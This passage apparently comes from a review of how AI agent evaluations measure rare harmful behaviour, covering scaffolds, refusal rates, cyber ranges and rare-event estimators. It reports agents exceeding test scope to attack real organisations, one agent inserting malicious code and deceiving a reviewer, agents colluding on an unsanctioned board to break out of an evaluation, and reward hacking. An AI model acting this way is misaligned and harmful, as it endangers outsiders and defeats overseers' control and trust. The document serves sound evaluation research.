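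To measure the effect of the format, he asked five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. He also ran both forms through a scaffold in which three calls each saw the full question and a fourth combined their answers. In multiple-choice form, the models gave 772 safe or correct answers out of 1,100 both with and without the scaffold. In open-ended form, they gave 837 with it and 843 without. The format therefore affected the total more than this scaffold, which left the question intact and had almost no effect. Part of the format gap may come from the scoring, since a program graded the multiple-choice answers and a language model graded the open-ended ones.

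The missing options aren't a simple explanation for the map-reduce results, however, because open-ended questions raised scores on TruthfulQA and BBQ, while map-reduce lowered them. To test the explanation more directly, Gringras added the options to every intermediate prompt and instructed the models to consider them. Five models each answered 200 questions, giving 854 safe answers out of 1,000 in direct calls, 681 with ordinary map-reduce and 784 with the options restored. This change recovered about 60% of the loss overall, but it recovered 91% for Opus and none for Llama. Some of the loss may occur when the final call has to match answers written without the options to one of them, but the added instruction could also have helped.

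A small comparison with a commercial framework, LangChain, supports the view that a scaffold's details matter more than its general type. On 50 BBQ questions, DeepSeek's score fell 28 points with Gringras's map-reduce scaffold but only 4 with LangChain's version, which includes the original question in every call.

The wording of a scaffold's internal prompts also affects scores. In another experiment, Gringras compared scaffolds that all made four calls and differed only in their instructions. Minimal instructions changed BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points for every model. Strong instructions to look for bias lowered it by 2 to 22 points. Most of the drop was on questions where the passage contained the answer but models more often replied that they couldn't tell. Strong instructions to look for misconceptions raised TruthfulQA accuracy by up to 19 points.

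### Refusals and fraud

Most of these scores are weak evidence of willingness to do harm, since a wrong answer on TruthfulQA may just be a mistake. The closest measure is how often a model refuses harmful requests, which make up 125 of the 500 prompts in the combined XSTest and OR-Bench test. With map-reduce, Llama refused 104 of these (83.2%), down from 118 (94.4%). One plausible reason is that the parts of a harmful request can look harmless by themselves, though Gringras did not test this.

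The overall score on this benchmark rose with map-reduce because models such as GPT-5.2 refused fewer harmless prompts. A model that answered every prompt, harmful or not, would score 75%, about the same as the average for direct calls. Measuring dangerous behaviour therefore requires a separate refusal rate for harmful prompts. Detecting refusals by keyword, as an earlier version of the paper did, would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

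The study measures average rates and was not designed to find rare events. If a scaffold raised the rate of compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 1%, a test with 125 prompts would have a 72% chance of producing at least one compliant answer. But the difference from zero would be statistically significant only with at least six compliant answers, or almost 5%. The study did find that one fairly uncommon failure became common with scaffolding. On ambiguous BBQ questions, DeepSeek gave the biased answer in 2.7% of direct calls and 28.9% of map-reduce runs.

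*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of agents by national AI institutes in the NAAIMES network, in which performance also depends heavily on willingness. Two agents attempted 156 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information in each of nine languages. In some tasks, the user asks for something harmful, and the agent passes only if it refuses outright. In others, the request is harmless, but a file or web page contains a malicious instruction that the agent should ignore. The institutes used a simple scaffold with few safeguards to bring out unsafe behaviour. The agents passed 46% and 23% of the tasks on average.

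Even these pass rates reflect both willingness and ability, since agents failed about 30% of the harmless tasks in English for purely technical reasons. Some agents also seemed to notice that the test was a simulation. One created a false identity as requested and then advised using "such simulations responsibly and ethically", so it might have behaved differently with more realistic tools.

The South Korean team ran one model five times at each of eleven temperatures from 0 to 1 and found no significant change in the pass rate. The main results come from a single run of each task. A rise in the failure rate from 0% to 1% would affect only one or two of the 156 tasks, too few to distinguish from chance.

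### Settings that changed success in hacking exercises

In a separate test of ability, the institutes ran two openly available models, which they call E and F, on the 40 tasks in Cybench and on 79 easier tasks from InterCode, which come from a hacking competition for high-school students. Each model attempted each task ten times, making 1,190 runs per model when a setting was run in full. The standard setup allowed 2.5 million tokens per run and included a command-line tool and a Python tool. The institutes then changed one setting at a time.

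| Change | Effect on the success rate |
|---|---|
| Temperatures between 0.55 and 1.15 | Significant decline at higher values for Model E, none for Model F |
| Prompts with extra reasoning instructions or a worked example | 1 to 6 points lower on InterCode, not significant |
| Python tool or command-line tools removed | Slightly lower, not significant |
| Token limit doubled to 5 million | Almost no further successes |

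The choice of benchmark mattered far more than any of these settings. In the prompt comparison, Model E with the standard prompt succeeded in 67.5% of runs on InterCode and 10.5% on Cybench. In their closing summary, Seah and colleagues name Model F as the model sensitive to temperature, but their analysis and charts show the decline for Model E. Model F's other sampling settings prevented it from choosing very unlikely words, which may have protected it from a similar decline.

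At the highest temperature, Model E tried more than twice as many different tool calls on InterCode as at the lowest, but its average score was 39% lower. The average doesn't show whether the more varied behaviour led to a few successes that the agent would never have had at a low temperature.

Removing the Python tool was a milder change than it sounds, because Python remained installed and agents started it from the command line instead. Their success rates changed little, but on InterCode, Model E used 13 times as many tokens and Model F 120 times as many. With a tighter limit, this extra token use could have turned successes into failures. The confidence intervals were also wide, so the lack of a significant effect does not show that prompts and tools are unimportant.

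The uncertainty in the average success rate fell over the first five attempts per task and then levelled off, so someone who only needs an average could reasonably stop there. But Model F had both successes and failures on 45 of the 79 InterCode tasks, and Model E on 39. Ten attempts would usually miss an event that has a 1% chance of happening on one task. If the event had that chance on every InterCode task, 790 runs would almost certainly include it, but the automatic grading recorded only whether the agent solved the task. Someone would have to search the transcripts for a harmful act to detect a rise in its rate from 0% to 1%.

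### Problems that only the transcripts show

Both agents failed one InterCode task in all ten attempts. According to the transcripts, the agent could not download a file because the sandbox could not find the web address, although the file opened in an ordinary browser. By the clean-record formula, ten failures put the success rate below 26%. That bound applies only to agents in that sandbox.

In another task, the instructions gave the wrong file name, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of environment problems in 40% of Model F's failed runs and 13% of Model E's. Agents could still solve the affected tasks in other ways, and Seah and colleagues think more capable models probably would have done so. The measured rates may still be too low.

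The two models also failed in different ways. Model F gave up in about 40% of its failed runs with the standard prompt. Model E rarely gave up, but in 55% of its InterCode and Cybench runs it repeated almost the same reasoning in consecutive steps. It reached the token limit in 81% of its failed Cybench runs. It wasted most of the extra tokens, though an evaluator who saw only the totals might have concluded that it needed a larger budget. A scaffold that detected repetition might have helped Model E more, and one that prevented quitting might have helped Model F.

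### More attempts, longer runs and attackers who adapt

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) removed the option to give up from their scaffold. They wanted to know how much an attacker could improve an agent with a small budget and no outside help. They used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, which is now old, so its success rates do not describe current risks.

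On 36 InterCode tasks, the agent averaged a 58% success rate in a single run with up to 20 rounds of interaction. The team ran each task 12 times, calculated pass@k for up to ten attempts, and varied the limit from 10 to 30 rounds. More attempts and more rounds both raised the success rate, but with diminishing returns. In longer runs, the agent often got stuck repeating the same command.

With less than $36 of computing (eight hours on one H100 processor), the best methods raised the success rate by more than 40% relative to the baseline, which would put it above 81%. The same agent could achieve a gain of this size with a second attempt at each task. If every task had a 58% chance of success, two attempts would give an 82% chance of at least one success.

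A higher success rate over repeated attempts helps only an attacker who can retry. Wei and colleagues therefore count only the single-run success rate for targets that do not reset, such as a login page that locks the account after a few errors.

Repeating an attempt with the same scaffold can also understate the danger from an attacker who learns from failures. When the model used its last failed run to revise the task prompt before trying again, it solved more tasks than with the same number of plain repetitions. The usual pass@k formula does not apply to these revised attempts, because each one depends on earlier ones.

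The team also trained the model on 33 of its own successful runs. After five passes through these examples, it did better on the test tasks with both single and repeated attempts. After ten passes, it succeeded even more often in single runs on the practice tasks, but its attempts had become more alike, and it did worse when given many. An evaluator who chose a version by average score could therefore have picked one less likely to find a rare solution.

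Pass@10 reflects rare successes better than an average does, but 12 runs per task are too few to detect very rare ones reliably. If an agent goes from never solving a task to solving it in 1% of runs, 12 runs have only an 11% chance of including a success.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports later tests by a UK AISI team of newer models with much higher token limits. Ten models attempted 71 hacking tasks, with five runs per task and up to 50 million tokens per run. The only feedback the agents received was whether they had solved the task. All ten models were still gaining successes as they approached the limit, whereas both models in the joint exercise had reached diminishing returns before 1 million tokens. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but a limit that hardly affects one model can hide much of another's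 ability.

*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares budgets by applying lower limits to completed runs after the fact, so chance differences between separate runs can't affect the result. Success on Cybench rose with the budget, though unevenly. On a defensive benchmark, where agents investigate security records, the extra budget often went to more searches after the agent had missed the decisive evidence.

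McFadyen and colleagues also measure which tasks are within a model's reach. They count a task only if the model solves it in at least two of five runs, to exclude lucky successes. This rule makes sense for tracking what models can do fairly reliably, but it discards most rare successes. If a model solves a task in 5% of runs, the chance of at least one success in five runs is 23%, but the chance of at least two is only 2%. At a success rate of 1%, the chance of even one success is only 5%, so five runs could not reliably detect a change from 0% to 1% on an individual task.

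## Records of dangerous-capability tests and incidents

A realistic cyberattack can take an agent many hours, so published results for a model often come from about ten runs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes many connected steps. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of a company's whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

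### Ten attempts at a 32-step attack

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* from April 2026. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. In May, AISI tested a later version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts.

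| Model and range | Attempts finished | Exact 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, The Last Ones | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April), The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (May), The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (May), Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

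The intervals assume independent runs. If the true success rate were 7%, ten attempts would produce three or more successes about one time in forty. If it were 65%, they would produce three or fewer about as often.

The increase from three successes to six is weak evidence of progress by itself. If two equally good checkpoints had nine successes between them, they would differ by three or more about 37% of the time. The comparison with Opus 4.6 is also weak, because if two equally good models had three successes between them, one of them would have all three 21% of the time. The six-step gap in the averages adds useful evidence because it uses partial progress from every run.

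The ability might not have shown up at all in fewer attempts. A model with a 30% success rate has a 34% chance (0.7³) of failing three attempts in a row, but only a 3% chance of failing ten. Several older models had fewer long attempts than Mythos Preview. For Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5, AISI has 15 runs each up to 10 million tokens but only five up to 100 million. A model with a 30% success rate would fail all five 17% of the time. The shorter runs can't fully make up for this, since the models kept making progress as their token budgets grew.

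Where an attempt fails also matters. In April, Mythos Preview could not finish Cooling Tower, a range built around the computers that control industrial equipment. It got stuck in the range's ordinary IT systems, so AISI did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial ones. A month later, the newer checkpoint finished the range three times. If AISI had started some of the April runs beyond the IT systems, it might have learned whether the older checkpoint could already complete the rest of the range.

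AISI does not name the scaffold in its April post, so it is hard to tell how much of the result is due to the model. The range also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore limits its conclusion to small, weakly defended networks that the attacker already has access to.

### A perfect record from the wrong starting point

AISI has since built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no planted route to success. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. An infrastructure problem cut short one further GPT-6 Astra run.

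Twelve runs without a failure leave little doubt, for an evaluator looking for a dangerous capability, that the models can do the task under these conditions. They are weaker evidence of how dependable the models are, because the failure rate could still be up to 22%. The same formula bounds the rate of a harmful event when none has been observed.

A configuration error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they still had no login credentials. All 23 successful runs began with this extra access, and repeating them in the same configuration would have reproduced the error. AISI plans to test the next version from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

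AISI said that better scaffolding, larger budgets or human guidance could all improve the results, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Where Sol failed, an attacker with a better scaffold might therefore get further with it than AISI did.

Extra runs would be expensive but feasible. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's median was 42.6 hours and $429 per solve. At these prices, the 300 runs needed to rule out a failure rate above 1% would cost roughly $50,000 for the newer model and $129,000 for the older one. Each set of runs would cover only one scaffold and one starting position.

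### Unsanctioned actions in July 2026

AISI ran the Zero Energy tests with internet access turned off. In July it had left internet access on during another cyber evaluation, and some agents used it to target real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models on two ranges. In 10 of those runs, AISI found a total of 19 actions beyond the test's intended scope.

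| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and to deceive the reviewer. The reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The agent was trying to solve the range, and nobody had told it to deceive anyone.

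AISI does not claim that the table shows rates of 21% for Mythos 5 and 3% for Sol, and there are good reasons not to read it that way. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used some of this material. Most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained line of activity, so the ten affected runs are not independent events.

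In some runs, an error in the prompt made the task appear to the agent to be unsolvable within its scope. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks may push models towards rule-breaking solutions. But some agents behaved the same way even with the instructions they needed, so the error doesn't fully explain the behaviour.

According to OpenAI, the prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems that were out of scope, but it did not explain how they could and could not use the open internet. AISI had provided the connection so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests, to measure the models' full ability. An evaluation without internet access could not have recorded any of these actions against outsiders, however many runs it contained. Zero Energy's clean separation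 from the internet is good containment for the same reason, but those runs therefore provide no evidence on whether the Astra models would have acted against outsiders.

The five models that took no unsanctioned actions averaged about nine runs each. Even if these runs were independent, nine clean runs from a single model would be consistent with a rate of unsanctioned actions of up to 28%. The table is therefore poor evidence that the behaviour was limited to Mythos 5 and Sol.

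AISI discovered the incident because its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, not because of the score for solving the range. Staff then searched all the runs using automated tools and expert review. AISI is now auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed, and adding monitoring that can flag or block such actions during a test.

### Recreating the incident in a simulation

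AISI later built a test that simulated the summer's events, including imitation internet targets, and ran it on GPT-6 Astra before the model's release. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack on software outside the permitted scope in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did. AISI had again switched off the cyber classifiers.

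Ten runs, the number AISI used for The Last Ones, would probably have revealed Astra's behaviour. At a rate of 29.2%, the chance of it not appearing in any of the ten is only 3%. For Sol, that chance is about 50%. The meaning of GPT-5.5's zero depends on how many runs it had. Astra's and Sol's percentages would fit 14 and 3 attacks in 48 runs each. If GPT-5.5 also had 48 runs, its true rate could be as high as 6%, almost the same as Sol's.

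Sol's 6.3% in September is not comparable with the one affected run out of 35 in July, because the September figure counts only completed attacks and the July figure counts any unsanctioned action. AISI also designed the September test around a situation that had already led to trouble, so its rates apply to that kind of situation and not to cyber tasks in general.

An automated reply in the setup may have affected Astra more than the other models. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and the reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when its reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. A scaffold that ended the run at the first question, or answered "no", might have produced a much lower attack rate for Astra without changing the rates for the other two. This resembles the earlier CAPTCHA case,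 in which Astra got past the check only after an automatic message told it to continue. AISI would have to run Astra with several replies to find out how much this one mattered.

AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. MindStudio, a software company, gives second-hand figures for Astra's unauthorised actions in simulated cyber challenges of 60 in 499 runs under one configuration and 2 in 500 under another. If these figures are right, the behaviour was fairly common under the first configuration, but a test of ten runs under the second would have about a 96% chance of missing it. A configuration can include the prompt, tools and safeguards as well as the scaffold, so the scaffold may not have caused the difference.

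OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes a test that put the models in the opposite order. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. In AISI's simulation, Astra completed four to five times as many attacks per run as Sol. Both results can be right, since Astra may behave better in everyday coding and worse on a hard cyber task with an apparent way around the rules.

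Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident, is sceptical of the improvement in other tests too. Transformer quotes him as saying that the fall in specific misbehaviours, from high rates with Sol to almost zero with Astra, looks like "papering over specific problems". This is his interpretation, and a real improvement would also produce low rates. AISI's simulation gives his concern some support, but it covers only one kind of situation, and Astra may have detected that it was simulated, which AISI considers the test's main limitation. AISI also concedes that tests based on past incidents cannot find kinds of failure that no earlier model has shown.

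### What a pass-or-fail score leaves out

The July actions would have been invisible in a table of solved ranges. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that evaluators should therefore study the full record of each run. Their definition of a log covers three things:

- Inputs, such as the task, the tools and all the instructions the agent received.
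- The execution, including the model's reasoning, its actions and the environment's replies.
- Outputs, meaning the agent's final answer and how the scorer judged it.

Researchers read hundreds of logs from well-known benchmarks and compared their findings with reports from safety organisations. Some successes were invalid, such as when agents in hacking exercises found the secret strings in online blogs. Some failures were also misleading. In some benchmarks, tool-use errors accounted for more than half of the failed tasks, and adding missing tools often raised performance by over 10%. An evaluator who saw only the scores could have mistaken either kind of result for evidence about the model's skill.

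Kirgis and colleagues also found that errors and ambiguities in τ-bench's airline tasks had caused evaluators to underestimate pass^5, the probability of succeeding in all five runs, by nearly 50%. This measure is especially sensitive to occasional faults. If the simulated customer spoiled one run in ten at random, even a perfect agent would complete all five only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

The same logs contained failures that the researchers expect would be catastrophic in real use. So the scores understated the agents' performance on some tasks and hid serious problems on others. On the same airline tasks, Kapoor and colleagues had earlier found agents that charged or refunded customers more than twice the correct amount. Two failed runs that both score zero can also differ greatly in severity. A coding agent might fail because it made a small syntax error or because it deleted a whole branch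 of the code.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators would still need to read logs even with better benchmarks, because designers cannot anticipate every shortcut and some dangerous behaviour leaves no trace in the outcome. For example, an agent might consider deceiving its evaluators and then answer honestly. The second reason seems hard to refute, because a scorer given only the answer could not distinguish this agent from one that never considered deception. Kirgis and colleagues accept that methods for reading logs are imperfect and do not claim that these methods are sufficient.

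The evidence needed depends on the question. Kirgis and colleagues recommend that an evaluator searching for deleted databases worry most about missing a case. Such deletions are rare, so the evaluator can easily check every suspected case by hand. An evaluator estimating how often something happens also needs to take more care with false alarms.

Harmful acts are easy to miss in the records of long attacks. At the median length, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 Zero Energy runs would total almost 900 million tokens, too many for people to read without automated help. If a search finds only 80% of harmful acts, 300 runs without a detected act can't rule out a rate of up to about 1.25%, compared with 1% for a perfect search. Even a perfect search can't reveal what the agents would have done with a tool or connection that the scaffold didn't provide.

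### Counting the runs in which an agent cheated

Evaluators may also have to decide how to score a run after reading its log. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a method with six independent runs per task. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for reward hacks, in which the agent satisfies the scorer without doing the intended work. Several people review the suspicious runs and decide whether to change their scores.

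GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes exploited flaws in METR's test environment. These cheating runs can be counted as failures, counted as successes or excluded, and each choice gives a different time horizon, so METR does not treat the estimates in its June 2026 post on the model as robust.

An agent's measured success rate can depend heavily on how cheating is counted. Suppose that on tasks that take a person eight hours, an agent succeeds honestly in two of six runs, cheats in two and fails in two. Its success rate is 33% (odds of 1 to 2) if cheating counts as failure, 50% (1 to 1) if the cheating runs are excluded, and 67% (2 to 1) if cheating counts as success.

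METR reads the 50% time horizon off a fitted curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. Suppose the agent's 50% horizon is five times its 80% horizon. Odds of 80% are 4 to 1, so making a task five times shorter multiplies the odds of success by four. Doubling the odds then has the same effect as making the task √5, or about 2.2, times shorter. If cheating changes the odds equally at every length, the three time horizons are:

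| Treatment of cheating runs | Success rate on eight-hour tasks | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 33% | 3.6 hours |
| Leave out | 50% | 8 hours |
| Count as successes | 67% | 17.9 hours |

The largest estimate is five times the smallest, although the agent's behaviour is identical. The largest estimate also exceeds 16 hours, above which METR considers measurements with its current tasks unreliable.

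No single way of scoring runs in which the agent cheated suits every purpose. Counting them as failures measures how often the agent did the intended work, but it might have succeeded honestly if the shortcut had not existed. Leaving them out assumes that the agent would have done as well in them as in the other runs, which is too generous if it mainly cheats when it is stuck. Counting them as successes makes sense only if the same shortcut would work outside the test. The number of cheating runs should also be reported separately, because it is itself a result for readers worried about rare harmful acts.

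Time horizons are also a poor guide to very high reliability. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, including very short ones, and the result would be more sensitive to broken tasks. With six runs per task, an agent that succeeds 99% of the time would pass all six 94% of the time. METR expects the 99% horizon to grow at a similar pace to the 50% and 80% horizons. This is a reasonable guess, but it covers only the trend in ordinary task success, not how often an agent does something harmful.

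### Agents that were not isolated from one another

The Hugging Face incident is a much larger example of agents influencing one another. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing machine-learning models and datasets, disclosed that autonomous agents had breached its systems. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had broken out of one of its internal cybersecurity evaluations.

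In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR believes they were trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less to steal the answers.

The 58% rate (700 of 1,200 agents) is not the chance that a single agent would attack an outside company, because some agents may have joined only because others had already started. Under the standard correction for related observations, with an assumed correlation of only 0.1 between any two agents, 1,200 agents would provide about as much information as ten independent ones.

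Communication can also change the average result. Suppose each of 100 agents has a 1% chance of finding a way to solve a task. If they are isolated, about one will succeed. If the first to find a solution can share it with the others, and all of them can use it, there is a 63% chance that all 100 succeed and a 37% chance that none do. An evaluator who believed the agents were isolated would draw the wrong conclusion from either outcome. For example, 100 successes would suggest a highly reliable ability, even though each agent alone would succeed in only 1% of attempts.

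Estimating how often incidents like the one at Hugging Face occur would require a count of comparable evaluations, including those in which nothing happened. The evaluation was also far from a controlled comparison of scaffolds. Many agents worked at the same time and found a way to communicate, and either fact could have mattered more than the software around each model. The case does show that separate sandboxes do not guarantee independent runs. Evaluators have to check for messages between agents, shared files and shared accounts before they calculate an interval.

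### Tests connected to the real internet

Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during its cybersecurity evaluations. A configuration error had left a third-party test environment connected to the open internet. Anadolu Agency (July 2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, identifies the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and dates the earliest evaluation to April, more than three months before the disclosure.

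OpenAI disclosed a similar error by Irregular, a company that tests its models for safety. Irregular had mistakenly given the models internet access, and they broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional company in the simulation, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Because the names matched, the models may have mistaken the real site for their assigned target. If so, they were following their instructions on the wrong site, which is a different failure from knowingly attacking an outsider, although the harm to the site's owner could be the same.

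Like case reports in medicine, these cases can show that a behavior is possible before anyone knows how common it is. The agents acted under conditions the evaluators had not intended, so a test that worked as planned would not have produced the same events. These cases differed from AISI's July evaluation, where internet access was deliberate, and from the Hugging Face incident, where the agents broke out. In all of them, harm required a connection to the outside. Nobody knows whether a different scaffold would have prevented it, because there is no published comparison in which the same models faced the same opportunity and only the scaffold changed.

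## Estimating failures too rare to sample

If an agent does something harmful in 1 of every 10,000 runs, an evaluator needs about 30,000 independent runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A developer whose customers start a million runs should expect it about 100 times. At $168 per run, the median price for GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's Zero Energy range, 30,000 runs would cost about $5 million.

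Measuring a failure's rate takes even more runs than seeing the failure once. By the variance formula for pass-or-fail results, estimating a small rate p with a standard error of 10% of p takes about 100/p runs, or a million runs for a rate of 1 in 10,000. *SCARCE* (2026) gives the corresponding figure for a rate of 1 in 100,000 as ten million model calls, and rules out that many for conversations with several turns.

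Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate such rates from far fewer samples. Most of their experiments use single answers from a language model, so it is unclear how well the methods work for agents.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

A query that produced only harmless answers in a test may still produce a harmful one occasionally. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a query produces the behaviour in question its elicitation probability, p. They use the highest values of p in a small test to forecast the highest values in a large deployment:

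1. Draw evaluation queries from the same source as the deployment queries, and estimate p for each.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p and can take any value.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit the line log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to the score that only one query in n exceeds. There S equals 1/n, so the forecast is ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a, which converts back into a probability.

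The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, which predicts this shape for the upper tails of many distributions. The line implies that each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has p = 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest in 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁶. Then −log₁₀ p has fallen from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75. The forecast is therefore 10^−4.5, or about 1 in 32,000, for 10,000 queries and about 1 in 2,400 for 100,000.

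Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 evaluation queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. The forecast was within a factor of ten in 72% of cases. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. When they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten.

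Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which a program can calculate in a single pass through the model. Real harmful answers take many forms, so the team also sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries. In that test, the average error for the riskiest query was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. But 100 answers can't measure probabilities far below 1%, so the test covered much more common failures.

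The forecast assumes that the line stays straight beyond the evaluation data and that the evaluation set includes the kinds of query that cause the worst failures. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show that these assumptions can fail on real queries. They used toxic prompts from a public collection of chats to forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models. They also point out that if a model's scores on common inputs carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no method that uses only common inputs can predict the rare scores.

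### Sampling from a less safe model

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate p for a single query with less compute. They first show that testing one answer per request can miss harmful behavior. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests, but with 10,000 random samples per request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

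Their method is importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations, which they calculate from the difference between safe and unsafe examples. They then sample k answers from the unsafe version and estimate the original model's rate as

p̂ = (1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here h(xᵢ) is 1 if a judge model labels answer xᵢ harmful and 0 otherwise, p(xᵢ) is the probability that the original model would write that answer, and q(xᵢ) is the probability that the unsafe version would. The ratio p/q corrects for the unsafe version's extra harmful answers.

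For example, suppose there is one harmful answer, which the original model gives with probability 0.0001 and the unsafe version with probability 0.2. In 500 samples from the unsafe version, about 100 are harmful. Each has a weight of 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001, the correct rate. In 500 samples from the original model, the evaluator would probably have seen no harmful answers.

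Angell and colleagues report that this method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition. They checked estimates from 1,000 samples against direct counts from 10,000, and most agreed closely. However, they left out queries with a direct count of zero, so every rate they checked against was at least 10⁻⁴, or one harmful answer in 10,000. The comparison therefore can't validate their much lower estimates, such as 5 × 10⁻¹².

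The estimate can also go wrong if the unsafe version fails differently from the original. Suppose the original model has two harmful answers, each with probability 0.00005, and the unsafe version gives the first with probability 0.2 but the second with probability only 0.0001. In 500 samples, there is a 95% chance that the second answer never appears, which leaves the estimate at about half the true rate. If it does appear, its weight of 0.5 raises the estimate to about ten times the true rate. The estimator is correct on average, but a typical result is too low and looks stable.

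In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this problem by training the unsafe version to make the event more common while penalising it for concentrating on a few ways of producing it. They tested the method on more than 300 events with known probabilities, some as low as 10⁻⁹. For one family of events rarer than 10⁻⁷, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, counting training. The models were small, with at most 2.6 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that one can't tell from the weights in a sample whether it has missed an important path to failure.

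*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, October 2026) combines reweighting with extrapolation. It studies failures that extra safety training has made rare, and reverses that training's change to the model's token probabilities until the failures become common. In one task, the model must compare two secret tokens without leaking information through the time the comparison takes. At the chosen degree of reversal, 124 of 1,024 answers used an insecure comparison. The method extends the trend from there back to the original models. It gets the slope from the token probabilities of the failures, so it doesn't need to measure the failure rate at several degrees of reversal.

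Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. Grading about 1,000 answers was enough to estimate failure rates down to about 10⁻⁵. Reweighting was more accurate than extrapolation for short expressions that fail in only one way. For longer functions that can fail in several ways, reweighting sometimes gave large errors that extrapolation avoided.

### Estimating risk without a failing input

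All these methods rely on samples, and importance sampling needs samples that fail. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* instead proposes to calculate the probability of a catastrophe from the structure of the network. One motive is that a model might deliberately behave well whenever it suspects it is being tested. Such a model would probably mistake a test for real use occasionally, but perhaps too rarely for testers to catch it.

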